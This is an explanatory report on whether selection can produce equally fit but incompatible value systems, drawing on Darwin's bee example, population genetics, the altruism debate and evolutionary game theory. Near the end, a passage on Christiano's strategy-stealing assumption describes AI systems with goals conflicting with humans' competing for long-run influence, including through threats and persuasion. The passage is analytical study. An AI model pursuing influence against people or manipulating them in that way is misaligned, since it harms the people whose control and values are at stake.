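# Can selection produce value systems that are equally fit but incompatible?

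## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection keeps inherited traits that succeed and discards traits that fail. The spread of customs and the training of artificial systems work in a similar way. When such a process selects among sets of values, must it settle on one, or could several succeed equally well while ranking the same outcomes in opposite orders? The question arises in evolutionary theory, game theory and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and how anyone could know them). An early thought experiment about bees raised a related question.

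Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near to ours. Attachment to companions is always present, whereas hunger or anger passes and leaves only a faint memory. An animal that remembers giving in to a passing impulse over a lasting instinct will therefore feel dissatisfied. Language then lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens obedience to them. This mechanism does not determine what the lasting instincts are for. Darwin concluded that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. These people would still have a conscience and feel that one course was right and the other wrong.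 He compared conscience to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things.

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish-born moral philosopher and campaigner for women's rights, reviewed the book in the spring of 1871. She warned that if people ever came to accept the theory, its triumph would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Her argument, in an essay that Alison Stone reprints with notes in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022), is more careful than that warning suggests. Cobbe granted that duties change with circumstances: in a world where nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry. She compared morals with geometry. A farmer cannot learn from a theorem about triangles and rectangles whether his field is a triangle. He has to measure it, and if someone adds a strip of land, the answer changes but the theorem remains true. She would not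 accept that the principles of conscience, and not only their applications, could be reversed. She thought no stretching of benevolence could cover what worker bees do to drones. If the hive people's conscience was as trustworthy as ours, she wrote, the moral compass had "no pole at all".

Henry Sidgwick, the utilitarian philosopher, reviewed Cobbe's collected essays in 1872 and thought she had misread Darwin. According to Stone's summary, he took Darwin to mean only that different actions promote the general happiness in different circumstances, which threatens nobody's morality. He also remarked that a "superior bee" would surely aspire to a milder way of controlling the hive's numbers. These points are in tension, because the first implies that the killing may be the right policy for a hive, while the second implies that a sufficiently thoughtful bee would give it up.

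Darwin answered both critics in a note to his second edition. Against Sidgwick he cited the practices that he attributed to "many or most savages", including female infanticide, and doubted that the superior bee's method would be any milder. Against Cobbe he replied that the bee's instincts had arisen for the good of the community, and he hoped that few people held their belief in virtue so weakly. Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, points out that the two answers conflict. If serving the community is enough to vindicate the bees, it also vindicates infanticide wherever infanticide served the community, which Darwin would hardly have wanted to approve. He never explained when a change of circumstances justifies a change of moral belief and when it merely causes one. Cobbe held that distant peoples thought infanticide useful but never a duty. Both she and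 Darwin relied on loose reports about such peoples, which are weak evidence.

The debate also leaves open whether the same conditions could produce different values. The bees and the Victorians lived under different conditions, so the example supports only the claim that different conditions can produce different values. Lillehammer notes that Darwin was vague about whether these conditions include only external matters, such as food and enemies, or also the creature's own body and instincts. The conditions differ on either reading, so a believer in one true morality can answer, as Sidgwick did, that there is a single standard and what it requires depends on the facts, much as the right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight.

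That answer depends on a difference in the facts. Suppose that two populations have the same bodies, food, enemies and numbers, but come to rank outcomes in opposite ways, and both thrive. Then no difference in circumstances explains the difference in values. The bee example leaves open the possibility that each set of conditions produces only one set of values. The sharper question is whether the same conditions can produce several. If they can, the modern contingency challenge (the argument that our moral beliefs are doubtful because a different history would have given us different ones) can be made without a history as strange as a beehive's.

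### Values and the processes that select them

In this report, a value system is a ranking of outcomes, or a set of rules for judging acts, that guides what its holder does. For example, a herder might say she would rather every household in the valley eat a little than her own eat well. This ranking counts as a value system if she shares her grain accordingly, but not if she only praises sharing.

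"Value system" is a descriptive term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes two senses of "morality": how people in fact judge and feel, which science can try to explain, and how people ought to live, whatever they happen to think. A value system is morality in the first sense, so Darwin's hive people have one whether or not they are right to kill their brothers. Judging a value system good or bad requires a further standard. The relevant kind here is impartial, meaning that it gives no extra weight to the judge, the judge's kin or the judge's group. One example is Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's.

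Fitness is the expected rate at which others inherit or copy a trait. Because it is the expected rate rather than the actual rate, two moths with the same camouflage are equally fit even if a bird happens to find only one of them. For a trained artificial system, fitness is the system's score under the training process.

Selection is the process by which variants of a trait that lead to greater success become more common. It is genetic when birds with a stronger urge to brood raise more chicks, who inherit the urge. It is cultural when farmers imitate the neighbour with the largest harvest and adopt his rules about sharing water along with his methods. Cultural fitness doesn't always depend on having children, since a monastery's rule of celibacy can spread through recruits. In training, an algorithm adjusts a system's internal numbers to raise its score, which strengthens any disposition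 that helps with the score, regardless of that disposition's other effects. Training usually changes one system step by step instead of selecting among many rivals, so results from population genetics apply to it only by analogy.

Chance also changes how common a trait is, which biologists call drift. If half the households on a small island bury their dead and half burn them, and a flood happens to drown mostly households that burn them, burial becomes the majority custom even though it was no better for anyone.

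Two further terms come from game theory. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. Driving on the right is one: where everyone else does it, a lone left-hand driver only has accidents. A pattern is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it can resist invasion by rare alternatives. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to someone who follows rule A on meeting someone who follows rule B. Rule A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, one of these holds:

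- E(A, A) > E(B, A), so that a deviant does worse against the majority than the majority does against itself; or
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B), so that a deviant does as well against the majority, but does worse than the majority on meeting another deviant.

Suppose two drivers who meet on the road each score 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. If a fraction x of drivers keep left and the rest keep right, a driver who keeps right can expect to score 1 − x per meeting, and one who keeps left can expect x. Keeping left scores higher only when more than half of drivers do it. Each convention is therefore evolutionarily stable once common, and drivers in a population that has settled on either one score 1 per meeting.

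Drivers who hum at the wheel and drivers who stay silent fare equally well whomever they meet. A population of silent drivers is therefore at an equilibrium, but it is not evolutionarily stable, because selection does not remove humming, which could become common by drift. The two sides of the road are also equally good in a sense, but selection keeps a population on whichever side it already uses.

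### When two value systems are equally fit

Exactly equal fitness must be very rare, but the question does not require it. For this question, two value systems are tied when the difference in their fitness is too small for selection to sort them reliably. The Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001) defines neutral mutations similarly, as those whose effects on fitness are either absent or so slight that drift controls their fate. Population genetics can quantify how slight those effects must be.

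Members of a diploid species carry two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals carries 2N copies. If a share p of those copies are variant A, and each copy of A leaves on average a fraction s more descendants than a copy of its rival, selection raises p by about s × p(1 − p) per generation. Chance also moves p up or down, because each generation is a finite sample of the last. This random change is called drift, and its variance per generation is p(1 − p)/(2N). Both expressions contain p(1 − p), so the relative strength of selection and drift depends on how s compares with 1/(2N). The geneticist Brian Charlesworth (2009) gives 1/(2N) as the rate at which drift makes isolated populations diverge, or makes a single population lose its variety. Selection determines which variant wins when s is well above 1/(2N), and chance mostly does when s is well below it. A graph of harmful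 mutations in *Intuiting the Strength of Negative Selection*, an online discussion, has its dividing line at the same place, N × s = 0.5, though the caption describes the line as rough.

Strictly, N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. The idealised population has random mating and no unusual spread in family sizes. N is commonly smaller than the actual number of individuals, since a few of them may leave most of the offspring.

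For N = 1,000 the threshold is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The evolution website Frozen Evolution works through this population. A new neutral mutation, starting as one copy, has a 0.05% chance of eventually replacing all its rivals. That is simply 1 in 2,000, since every copy has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all later ones. With an advantage of 0.01 the chance rises to 2%, and with a disadvantage of 0.001 it falls to 0.004%. These figures agree with a formula due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, on which a variant with starting share p takes over with probability

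(1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

The same formula covers two variants that begin with half the population each, which is closer to a contest between established value systems.

| Advantage s (N = 1,000) | Chance that a single new copy takes over | Chance of taking over from a half share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | above 99.9% |
| 0.0005 (the threshold) | 0.12% | 73% |
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 55% |
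| 0 | 0.05% | 50% |
| −0.001 | 0.004% | 12% |

When two variants start out equally common and their fitness difference is twenty times the threshold, the fitter one almost always wins. Its chance of winning falls gradually as the difference shrinks, to about three in four at the threshold and 55 in 100 at a fifth of it. The threshold is therefore only an approximate boundary for calling two variants tied.

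How close in fitness two value systems must be to count as nearly tied depends heavily on population size. Kimura argued in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* that drift can nullify even positive selection, depending on the effective size of the population. In an isolated band with an effective size of 50, the threshold below which chance can outweigh a fitness advantage is 0.01, so an advantage of 0.005 can be lost. In a well-mixed population of a million, the threshold is 0.0000005. To say that two value systems are tied in a large population is therefore to say that their fitnesses are almost identical, which is a strong claim unless the two lead to the same behaviour.

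Two value systems can also exist side by side without being equally fit, because the fitter one may take a long time to replace the other. Frozen Evolution gives the average time for a mutation to take over as 4N generations if it is neutral and (2/s) × ln(2N) generations if selection favours it. With N = 1,000 and s = 0.01, the second expression comes to about 1,500 generations, or some 38,000 years at 25 years a generation. A favoured variant that starts with a half share is close to certain to take over, but both variants would still be common early on. The advantage would stay the same only if conditions remained fairly constant throughout.

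Values are not single genes, so these numbers only illustrate the logic. A population of N people has 2N copies of a gene but at most N carriers of a custom, so under comparable assumptions the threshold for a custom that each person either holds or lacks is nearer 1/N. Learners who prefer to copy the majority, or who copy inaccurately, complicate the estimate further. In training, randomness in a system's starting state and in the order of its training examples plays the role of drift. Two dispositions are tied if the gap between their scores is too small for training to favour one reliably, and no formula as simple as 1/(2N) gives this threshold.

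"Equally successful" has a further ambiguity, separate from population size. It may mean that two value systems do equally well when they compete inside one population, or that two separate populations, each with its own value system, do equally well. Driving conventions can be equal in the second sense but not the first. A country that keeps left may be as safe as one that keeps right, but in either country a driver who keeps to the other side is in serious danger.

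The reverse can also happen. If some people in a village throw their waste into the stream above the drinking place and others throw it in below, with equal effort, everyone still drinks the same water and falls ill equally often, so neither habit has an advantage within the village. But a village where everyone throws waste in below will outgrow one where everyone throws it in above.

Darwin's reply to Cobbe already contains the ambiguity. Piers Hale's *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* shows that Darwin appealed to the natural selection of groups as well as individuals to explain how concern for others arose. "The good of the community" is a claim about how one hive fares against another, and it leaves open whether a bee that spared her brothers would do better or worse than her sisters in the same hive. Anyone who claims that two value systems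 are equally fit therefore has to state the level at which they compete.

### When two value systems are incompatible

Two value systems are incompatible if there is at least one pair of outcomes, X and Y, that cannot both occur and that the systems rank in opposite orders. They may agree about everything else.

The definition excludes some differences that look like disagreements. Economists and philosophers often represent a ranking by a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. The choice of numbers is largely a matter of convention. Multiplying them all by ten and adding seven changes no preferences, just as switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Two holders whose utilities differ only in this way have the same value system.

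An uneven rescaling of utilities can preserve the ranking of outcomes but change preferences between gambles. Suppose that one person gives outcomes A, B and C the utilities 0, 1 and 4, and another gives them 0, 1 and 1.5. Both prefer C to B and B to A. Each must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The toss has an expected utility of 2 for the first person, who takes it, and 0.75 for the second, who refuses. If gambles count as outcomes, as they must for anyone who acts under uncertainty, the two value systems are incompatible. Only a rescaling that multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant always preserves preferences between gambles.

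Cobbe's distinction between principles and their applications rules out another kind of false conflict. People who build steep roofs where it snows and flat roofs where it does not may have identical values. We can check by describing the outcomes fully, including the snow, and asking both groups to rank the same pair. On Sidgwick's reading of the bee example, Darwin's hive people might give the same ranking as us. Given a full description of life in a hive, they and we would endorse the same policy, because both want the general happiness. On Cobbe's reading, the rankings would differ. Darwin's text does not settle which reading is right, which is one reason the example is limited evidence about incompatibility.

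What remains after these exclusions is real incompatibility, and it comes in kinds that have little to do with one another.

Some value systems differ only in situations that their holders have never faced. On an island that no ship has ever reached, for example, half the people might be willing to feed shipwrecked strangers and half might want to drive them off, though they live alike in every other respect. The tested range is the set of situations in which selection or training has acted on behaviour. Two value systems are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same choices throughout that range, and selection on behaviour cannot favour one over the other. The islanders' disagreement is as serious as any other, but it will not affect how any of them fare until a ship is wrecked.

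Other value systems lead people to act differently in ordinary life. If one village gives all the land to the eldest child and the next village divides it equally, the difference affects who gets land whenever a landowner dies, so selection has many chances to act on it. If two such systems are equally fit, that therefore needs an explanation, such as the one for driving on the left or the right, where each rule does well because other people already follow it.

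Finally, value systems can have the same form but different beneficiaries. For example, two groups share a river, and every member of each holds the rule "my group first", with the same feelings behind it. But one group ranks "the water goes to the northern fields" above "the water goes to the southern fields", and the other ranks them the other way round. Since a value system here is a ranking of outcomes, the two groups have different and incompatible value systems.

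This kind of incompatibility is probably common. Darwin thought that animals direct sympathy only towards members of their own community, not their whole species, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an evolved tendency to favour kin and one's own group as a possible explanation of some present-day moral beliefs. If the two groups are alike in numbers and land, exchanging their names changes nothing about how well either rule works, so the two rules must be equally fit. This symmetry also makes them weak evidence that selection can produce different moralities, because a sceptic can fairly say that both groups on the river have the same morality and each applies it to itself. The groups would still be in conflict over the water. But a more interesting example of equally fit, incompatible values would need value systems that still differed if the two groups changed places.

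## Different motives behind the same behaviour

Equally fit values can also conflict when people do the same thing from different motives. One parent may want her child to be well, while another only wants the crying to stop. Their values would still differ if they changed places, but both feed the child, and the child grows equally well. A motive affects fitness only through the behaviour it causes and the resources it takes to have. Two motives that cause the same behaviour and take the same resources are therefore equally fit.

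### Three parents and a pill

Suppose three parents live in a crowded camp where everyone can hear everyone else. Each gets up at night to feed a hungry child. Ada does it because she wants the child to be well. Bruno does it because he wants to end the distress that the crying causes him. Clara does it because she wants the good opinion of her neighbours, who approve of parents who feed their children.

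An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something because the person thinks it will get her something else. All three parents want the child to eat, but only Ada's desire for the child's good is ultimate. Psychological altruism is the view that people have some ultimate desires for the well-being of others, and psychological egoism denies it. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2006) distinguishes psychological altruism from evolutionary altruism, which is behaviour that reduces the spread of an animal's own genes and helps another's. Ada is an altruist only in the psychological sense, since feeding her own child helps her genes to spread.

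The parents' rankings conflict. Ada would rather the child eat while she stays upset than the child go hungry while she is calm. Bruno has the opposite preference. In the camp nobody ever has to choose between these outcomes, because the only way to stop the crying is to feed the child.

Then a trader arrives with a pill that removes the distress and takes less effort than cooking. Bruno swallows it and goes back to sleep. Ada may take one too, but she feeds the child first. Clara also feeds the child, since the pill does nothing for her reputation. Distinguishing her motive from Ada's requires a different change, such as a move to a house out of others' earshot.

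| Situation | Ada (the child's welfare) | Bruno (relief from distress) | Clara (approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp, no pill | feeds | feeds | feeds |
| Camp, with the pill | feeds | takes the pill | feeds |
| Isolated house, no pill | feeds | feeds | does not feed |

Selection can begin to remove Bruno's motive only once the pill is on sale and parents like him lose children. If half the parents are like Bruno when the trader arrives, half the children go hungry that night, no matter how many generations of parents fed their children reliably before then. Until the trader arrived, an observer with a complete record of the camp's meals could not have told Ada from Bruno. Designers of machine-learning systems face the same difficulty when a reward is consistent with several aims.

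An experimenter might try to settle the matter by offering people something like the pill. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson think social psychology has failed to prove the altruist's case, because someone can always explain helpful behaviour by an internal reward, a psychological benefit that the helper gets from helping. Perhaps Ada ignores the pill because she would feel guilty if she slept. A second pill that prevented guilt would test this, but an egoist could then suggest that she feeds the child out of pride.

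### Is care for the child more reliable?

Sober and Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that evolutionary reasoning can make progress where the experiments have not. In their view, Ada and Bruno were never equally fit, because a parent who cares about the child will feed it more dependably. As Stich sets out the argument, for selection to favour a mechanism, some ancestors must have had it, it must do its job reliably, and it must not use too much energy. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that care was less available than the desire for relief, or that it used more energy, so their argument rests on reliability.

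Bruno's mechanism has an extra step, because after believing that the child is hungry he must feel bad about it, and sometimes he will not. His feelings must also be strong enough that the pleasure of seeing his children thrive exceeds that of chocolate ice cream or a massage, which, they suggest, may take some "tricky engineering". Neither point persuades Stich, because fear works in the same way. An animal could have had an ultimate desire to protect itself whenever it believed it was in danger. Natural selection instead produced fear, and made the sight of a tiger much more frightening than the thought of a stubbed toe. Stich credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that Ada needs tuning too, since her desire to help the child has to outweigh her many other desires.

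Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both motives would do better than one with only the desire for relief. If each motive fails independently on one night in a hundred, both fail on only one night in ten thousand. Stich accepts the logic but points out that backups have disadvantages, and that natural selection often does without them. Humans, for example, have only one heart and one liver. Sober and Wilson therefore need a reason to think that the extra reliability outweighs the disadvantages, and they do not give one.

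Sober and Wilson's best argument concerns learning. Bruno feeds the child because he believes this will end his own distress. If the child falls ill and keeps crying after every meal, a parent who learns from experience may conclude that feeding does not work, and stop. They say the instrumental desire will last only if its holder is "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Ada's motive does not depend on that belief, so she would not have the same reason to stop.

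Stich calls this argument powerful, and then describes how the illusion might come about. Some mental states, which he calls sub-doxastic, guide inference as beliefs do but hardly respond to evidence. His main example is the grammatical rules behind speech, which, on Noam Chomsky's account, speakers follow even while holding quite mistaken theories about them. If Bruno's link between feeding and relief is of this kind, a bad winter will not weaken it. He will feed the child as dependably as Ada, and the two motives will again be equally fit. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out the possibility that parents are egoists. In a later talk, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, he went further and suggested that it may be premature to look for an evolutionary explanation while it remains far from clear that psychological altruism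 exists.

Neither side estimates the difference in reliability, and even a very small one could matter. Suppose that parents like Bruno raise one fewer child in every 500 than parents like Ada, so that s is about 0.002, and, for simplicity, that a single gene determines the motive. If the two kinds start out equally common in a population with an effective size of 1,000, Kimura's formula gives the caring parents a 98% chance of eventually replacing the others. In an isolated band of 50, their chance is only 55%. So in a large population, Stich's argument works only if the sticky belief is almost exactly as dependable as love. That seems a demanding condition, although he could reply that love also lapses.

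What Bruno does with the pill depends on how sticky his belief is. If he can learn that the pill works, he will take it, and the tie breaks as before. If he cannot believe that anything except feeding will calm him, he feeds the child whether or not he has a pill. But then it becomes hard to say how his value system differs from Ada's, because his desire for relief no longer leads him to do anything different.

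### Preferences that evolve through the behaviour they cause

Economists have studied the same problem with explicit games. Ordinary evolutionary game theory gives each individual a fixed strategy. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, individuals have preferences and choose their own strategies. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, describe the process, which has three steps:

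1. People's preferences, together with what they expect of others, determine how they behave.
2. Their behaviour earns material payoffs, which count as fitness.
3. Preferences that earn more fitness become more common.

Preferences need not match fitness payoffs. Someone may want revenge or fairness, and that preference will spread if the behaviour it causes happens to increase fitness.

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs as an illustration. Two people each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 5 each, and if both defect, they get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Selfish people defect whatever they expect the other to do, because 7 is more than 5 and 3 is more than 2, so a population of them earns 3 each.

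Reciprocators like mutual cooperation best but would rather defect than be the only one to cooperate. If a few of them join the population, how they fare depends on whether people can observe each other's preferences.

Suppose first that people can observe one another's preferences. A reciprocator who meets a selfish person defects, and both earn 3. Two reciprocators can cooperate and earn 5 each. If people meet at random and reciprocators make up a share e of the population, reciprocators average 3 + 2e while selfish people still earn 3, so reciprocators spread. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, credit Arthur Robson with this mechanism, called the "secret handshake". Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) generalised the result by allowing every possible preference and varying the chance that people observe one another's preferences.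 They found that when observation is perfect, only efficient behaviour can survive, meaning behaviour that earns the highest payoff possible when everyone behaves the same way.

If preferences are hidden, a rare reciprocator expects strangers to defect, so she defects too. She earns 3 like everyone else, so selection favours neither her nor her selfish neighbours. Someone who cooperates with everybody earns only about 2 while she is rare, and soon disappears. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that self-interested behaviour prevails in this case. But the reciprocator shows that people who behave this way need not have self-interested values. If drift made reciprocators common enough to trust strangers, selfish people would exploit them and selection would make them rare again.

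People can read one another's motives to some degree, so the intermediate cases matter. Tu and Juang give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable for any positive chance of observing preferences, however small. The payoffs above show why. Suppose each newcomer has a 10% chance of recognising another of her kind, independently of whether the other recognises her, and cooperates only when she does. When two newcomers meet, both cooperate 1% of the time, only one cooperates 18% of the time, for an average payoff of 4.5 between them, and both defect the other 81% of the time. Newcomers therefore average about 3.29 with each other, and they lose nothing against anyone else. This works only if the recognition is genuine, because a selfish person who could fake the signs would collect 7 by defecting against a newcomer who cooperated.

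Selection can therefore favour one of two motives that lead to the same acts, if other people can see the motives and respond to them. A potential spouse who could tell Ada's motive from Bruno's might well choose Ada.

Wang and Wu extend this idea by letting people choose their partners. Purely selfish preferences can fail in their model because selfish pairs may settle for inefficient play. People who care only about the pair's total payoff can also fail, because they accept too small a share of it. Two other classes of preference, with very different attitudes to outsiders, can prevail when types are visible. People in the first class put efficient play first and their own payoff second. Those in the second, whom Wang and Wu call parochial, get utility only from dealing with their own type, and want the total payoff within such pairs to be as high as possible. If types are hidden, only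 the parochial class keeps its advantage. Someone in the first class who considers leaving a bad partner can't be sure of the next one's type, whereas a parochial person loses nothing by leaving an outsider, since she gets no utility from any outsider.

Models of this kind usually identify which behaviour survives, but not the motives behind it. A model that allows every preference also allows mimics, who want something else but act as the majority does. The simplest mimic in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-Player Games* (Tu and Juang, 2018) is a person who is indifferent between all outcomes. She can copy the incumbents and coexist with them indefinitely. The paper therefore studies which outcomes of a game can last and does not try to predict which preferences will emerge.

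### Alger and Weibull's formula

Relatives, neighbours and members of the same religion meet more often than they would by chance, and they often have the same values because they got them from the same source. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied which preferences survive when people meet in this way and cannot observe each other's preferences. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that someone with a very rare preference meets another person who has it. At σ = 0 people meet at random, and at σ = 1 people meet only those who share their preferences.

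The preferences that Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, single out combine selfishness with a kind of morality. A person who plays x against someone who plays y has the utility

u = (1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The first term contains the payoff she actually gets. The second contains the payoff she would get if the other person did the same as she does, which is a version of Kant's test of acting only on rules that one could will everybody to follow. The number k, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. A person with k = 0 is selfish.

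In the prisoner's dilemma above, the formula implies that two people with the same k never cooperate if k is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if k is at least 2/3. In between, each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k). At k = 1/2, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and earns about 4.56 on average.

The first half of the stability theorem concerns a population of moralists in which k equals σ. If these moralists have only one best reply to their own behaviour, they earn strictly more than any rare newcomers who behave differently. Under the second half, some newcomer can invade any other population whose residents have a single settled way of behaving that these moralists would not adopt, provided that every strategy has some possible type who always prefers it.

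A rare newcomer who plays y meets residents, who play x, with probability 1 − σ and her own kind with probability σ, so her average fitness is (1 − σ)·π(y, x) + σ·π(y, y). This is also the utility that a moralist with k = σ would get from playing y. The residents have already chosen the strategy that maximises it, so no newcomer can do better.

To see the theorem at work, let σ and k both be 1/2 and let different newcomers try to enter.

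| Rare newcomer | How often she cooperates | Payoff against residents | Payoff against her own kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | never | 5.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| Unconditional cooperator | always | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Altruist who gives the other's payoff half the weight of her own | two times in three | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 |

The residents earn 4.56, so the first two newcomers fail. Under the same conditions, rare cooperators could invade a selfish population, because they would average 3.5 while its members earn 3.

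The altruist does as well as the moralist. She adds k times the other person's payoff to her own and never considers what would happen if everyone acted as she does, but in this game altruists and moralists with the same k cooperate equally often, whatever k is. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that their theorem's guarantee does not cover such newcomers. They note that if the set of possible preferences is rich enough, no type is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because some other type will always respond with the same strategy and earn the same.

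Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that the theorem does not favour morality over altruism, even where the two lead to different behaviour. Their example is a game in which two people contribute effort to a shared good. Some versions of it have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so neither side has a defined payoff. Moralists still count as stable in these versions, because the definition requires them to win in every equilibrium, and that holds automatically when there are none. Alger and Weibull had noticed this possibility and called it a "walk over". Akdeniz and colleagues repair the example by letting people randomise, in either of two ways. Under the first, moralists and altruists behave differently and the altruists can invade. Under the second, the moralists are safe, but every equilibrium between them is also an equilibrium between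 altruists. An earlier paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, offered a counterexample to the original result and a way to repair it.

The converse does not hold, since altruists can settle into equilibria that moralists would leave. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) shows this with a choice between two norms, A and B. Suppose each person gains 4 for every other person who joins her in choosing A, or 1 for every other person who joins her in choosing B. If everyone has settled on B, an altruist stays with B, because switching alone would help nobody. A moralist also considers what would happen if others switched too, so she moves to A even on her own if k is above 1/4. With k = 0.1, she waits until about 13% of the others have moved. Altruists and moralists who both follow B can therefore start to behave differently when a better norm is invented,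 much as Bruno and Ada did when the pill arrived.

Caring about others can also make cooperation harder to sustain. The same paper considers a prisoner's dilemma that two people repeat forever, with payoffs of 10 for a lone defector, 6 each for cooperation, 2 each for defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Selfish people can keep cooperation going by threatening to defect forever after any betrayal, as long as each round matters at least half as much to them as the one before. Altruists who give the other's payoff a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cannot do this. They care too much about each other to carry out the threat, and without it each would still defect if the other cooperated.

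Where the theorem applies, it determines how people behave in the game that supplied their fitness, but not why they behave that way or how they rank outcomes that the game never included. A population that cooperates two times in three might contain moralists, altruists and people who consult an oracle that happens to recommend those odds. They could disagree completely about the treatment of animals or strangers, and selection in this game would not remove the disagreement. Their motives might still differ in fitness because of the resources each requires. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* draws attention to the resources an agent needs to learn and carry out a strategy, which may be greater for some ways of reaching a decision than for others.

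### Different ends that call for the same means

The parents in the camp acted alike because they had few options. People who plan far ahead may act alike even with many options, because more resources would help with almost any distant goal. Two such planners with opposite goals may both begin by saving, building and expanding.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, applied this idea to space settlement in a 2012 essay, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He argued that a civilisation that also wants its colonies to contain happy lives has only a small disadvantage against one that cares only about expansion. It can settle the stars first and use most of what it has gained for happy lives afterwards.

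The timing of spending on happiness matters a good deal. Suppose a civilisation grows by 5% per period by reinvesting everything, while a rival spends one hundredth of its growth on happiness each period and so grows by 4.95%. After 100 periods the rival is still 95% as large, but after 1,000 it is 62% as large, and it keeps falling behind. A civilisation that postpones all such spending loses nothing. So the tie is close for patient value systems, but over long stretches it fails for those that insist on happiness now.

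The argument works equally well for other goals. A civilisation that wanted to fill the galaxy with monuments nobody would ever see could also expand first and build later. While expanding, it would behave just like the civilisation that wanted to make people happy, and their conflict would become visible only when they began to use their resources for their goals. Until then, neither goal affects growth, so selection does not preserve it, and errors in passing it on could gradually change it, much as drift changes a neutral gene. Far-sighted planners might guard against this, but the precautions would also take resources.

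In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a related claim about a future in which people compete with AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that whatever strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use a similar strategy to gain a similar amount. The name comes from game theory arguments in which one player can copy any strategy that would work for the other. If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the resources should end up with most of the influence, and their values will not put them at a disadvantage. This influence is flexible, meaning that its holders can decide later what to use it for.

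Christiano listed many ways in which the assumption could fail. People might be unable to build AI systems that share their goals, and would then have no one to carry out the copied strategy for them. People also need food and breathable air, and a rival that needs neither could gain by putting both at risk. A rival might also persuade people to want something else. And many people may never try to gain influence over the distant future, because they care more about their own lives and families.

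Some of these failures come from human bodies and abilities, and would trouble people whatever they valued. Threats, which are also on Christiano's list, depend on what people value. A rival's threat to make people suffer gives a side that wants people to be happy something to lose, but the builders of monuments, who do not care whether anyone suffers, could ignore it.

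## Different norms that are each stable once common

Ada and Bruno were equally fit because they behaved the same way. Two villages with different inheritance rules behave differently, so if they are equally fit, there must be another explanation. A norm is a rule that most members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. What is best for a person to do often depends on which norm her neighbours already follow. A woman who left all her land to her eldest child would be respectable in one village and might lose her friends in the other.

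### Why repeated dealings allow many norms

Suppose the same people play a game repeatedly with no known last round, and they care enough about later rounds. Then any pattern of play can last as an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more on average than she could secure for herself if the others did their worst to her. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists widely knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

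To see why it holds, suppose two neighbours, Dora and Edith, share a wall. Each season, each of them either helps to mend it or shirks. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If both help, each gets 5, and if neither does, each gets 3. If only one helps, she gets 2 and the shirker gets 7. They settle on a pattern of who helps when, and both understand that if either departs from it, neither will ever help again. A neighbour tempted to shirk compares her gain this season with her losses in all the later ones. If later seasons matter enough to her, she keeps to the pattern.

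| Pattern | Dora's average | Edith's average | Least weight on each season, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always help | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Both help in odd seasons, only Edith in even ones | 6 | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Both help in odd seasons, only Dora in even ones | 3.5 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Both help one season in ten | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.93 |
| Neither ever helps | 3 | 3 | none |

Each neighbour can secure 3 by always shirking, so to be stable a pattern only has to be worth more than 3 to both of them. It can favour Dora or Edith, and it can waste most of what they might have gained. Following the economist Ken Binmore, *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* includes among the equilibria any outcome that the players might agree on if they could write enforceable contracts. The hard problem for a society is then to select one of these equilibria.

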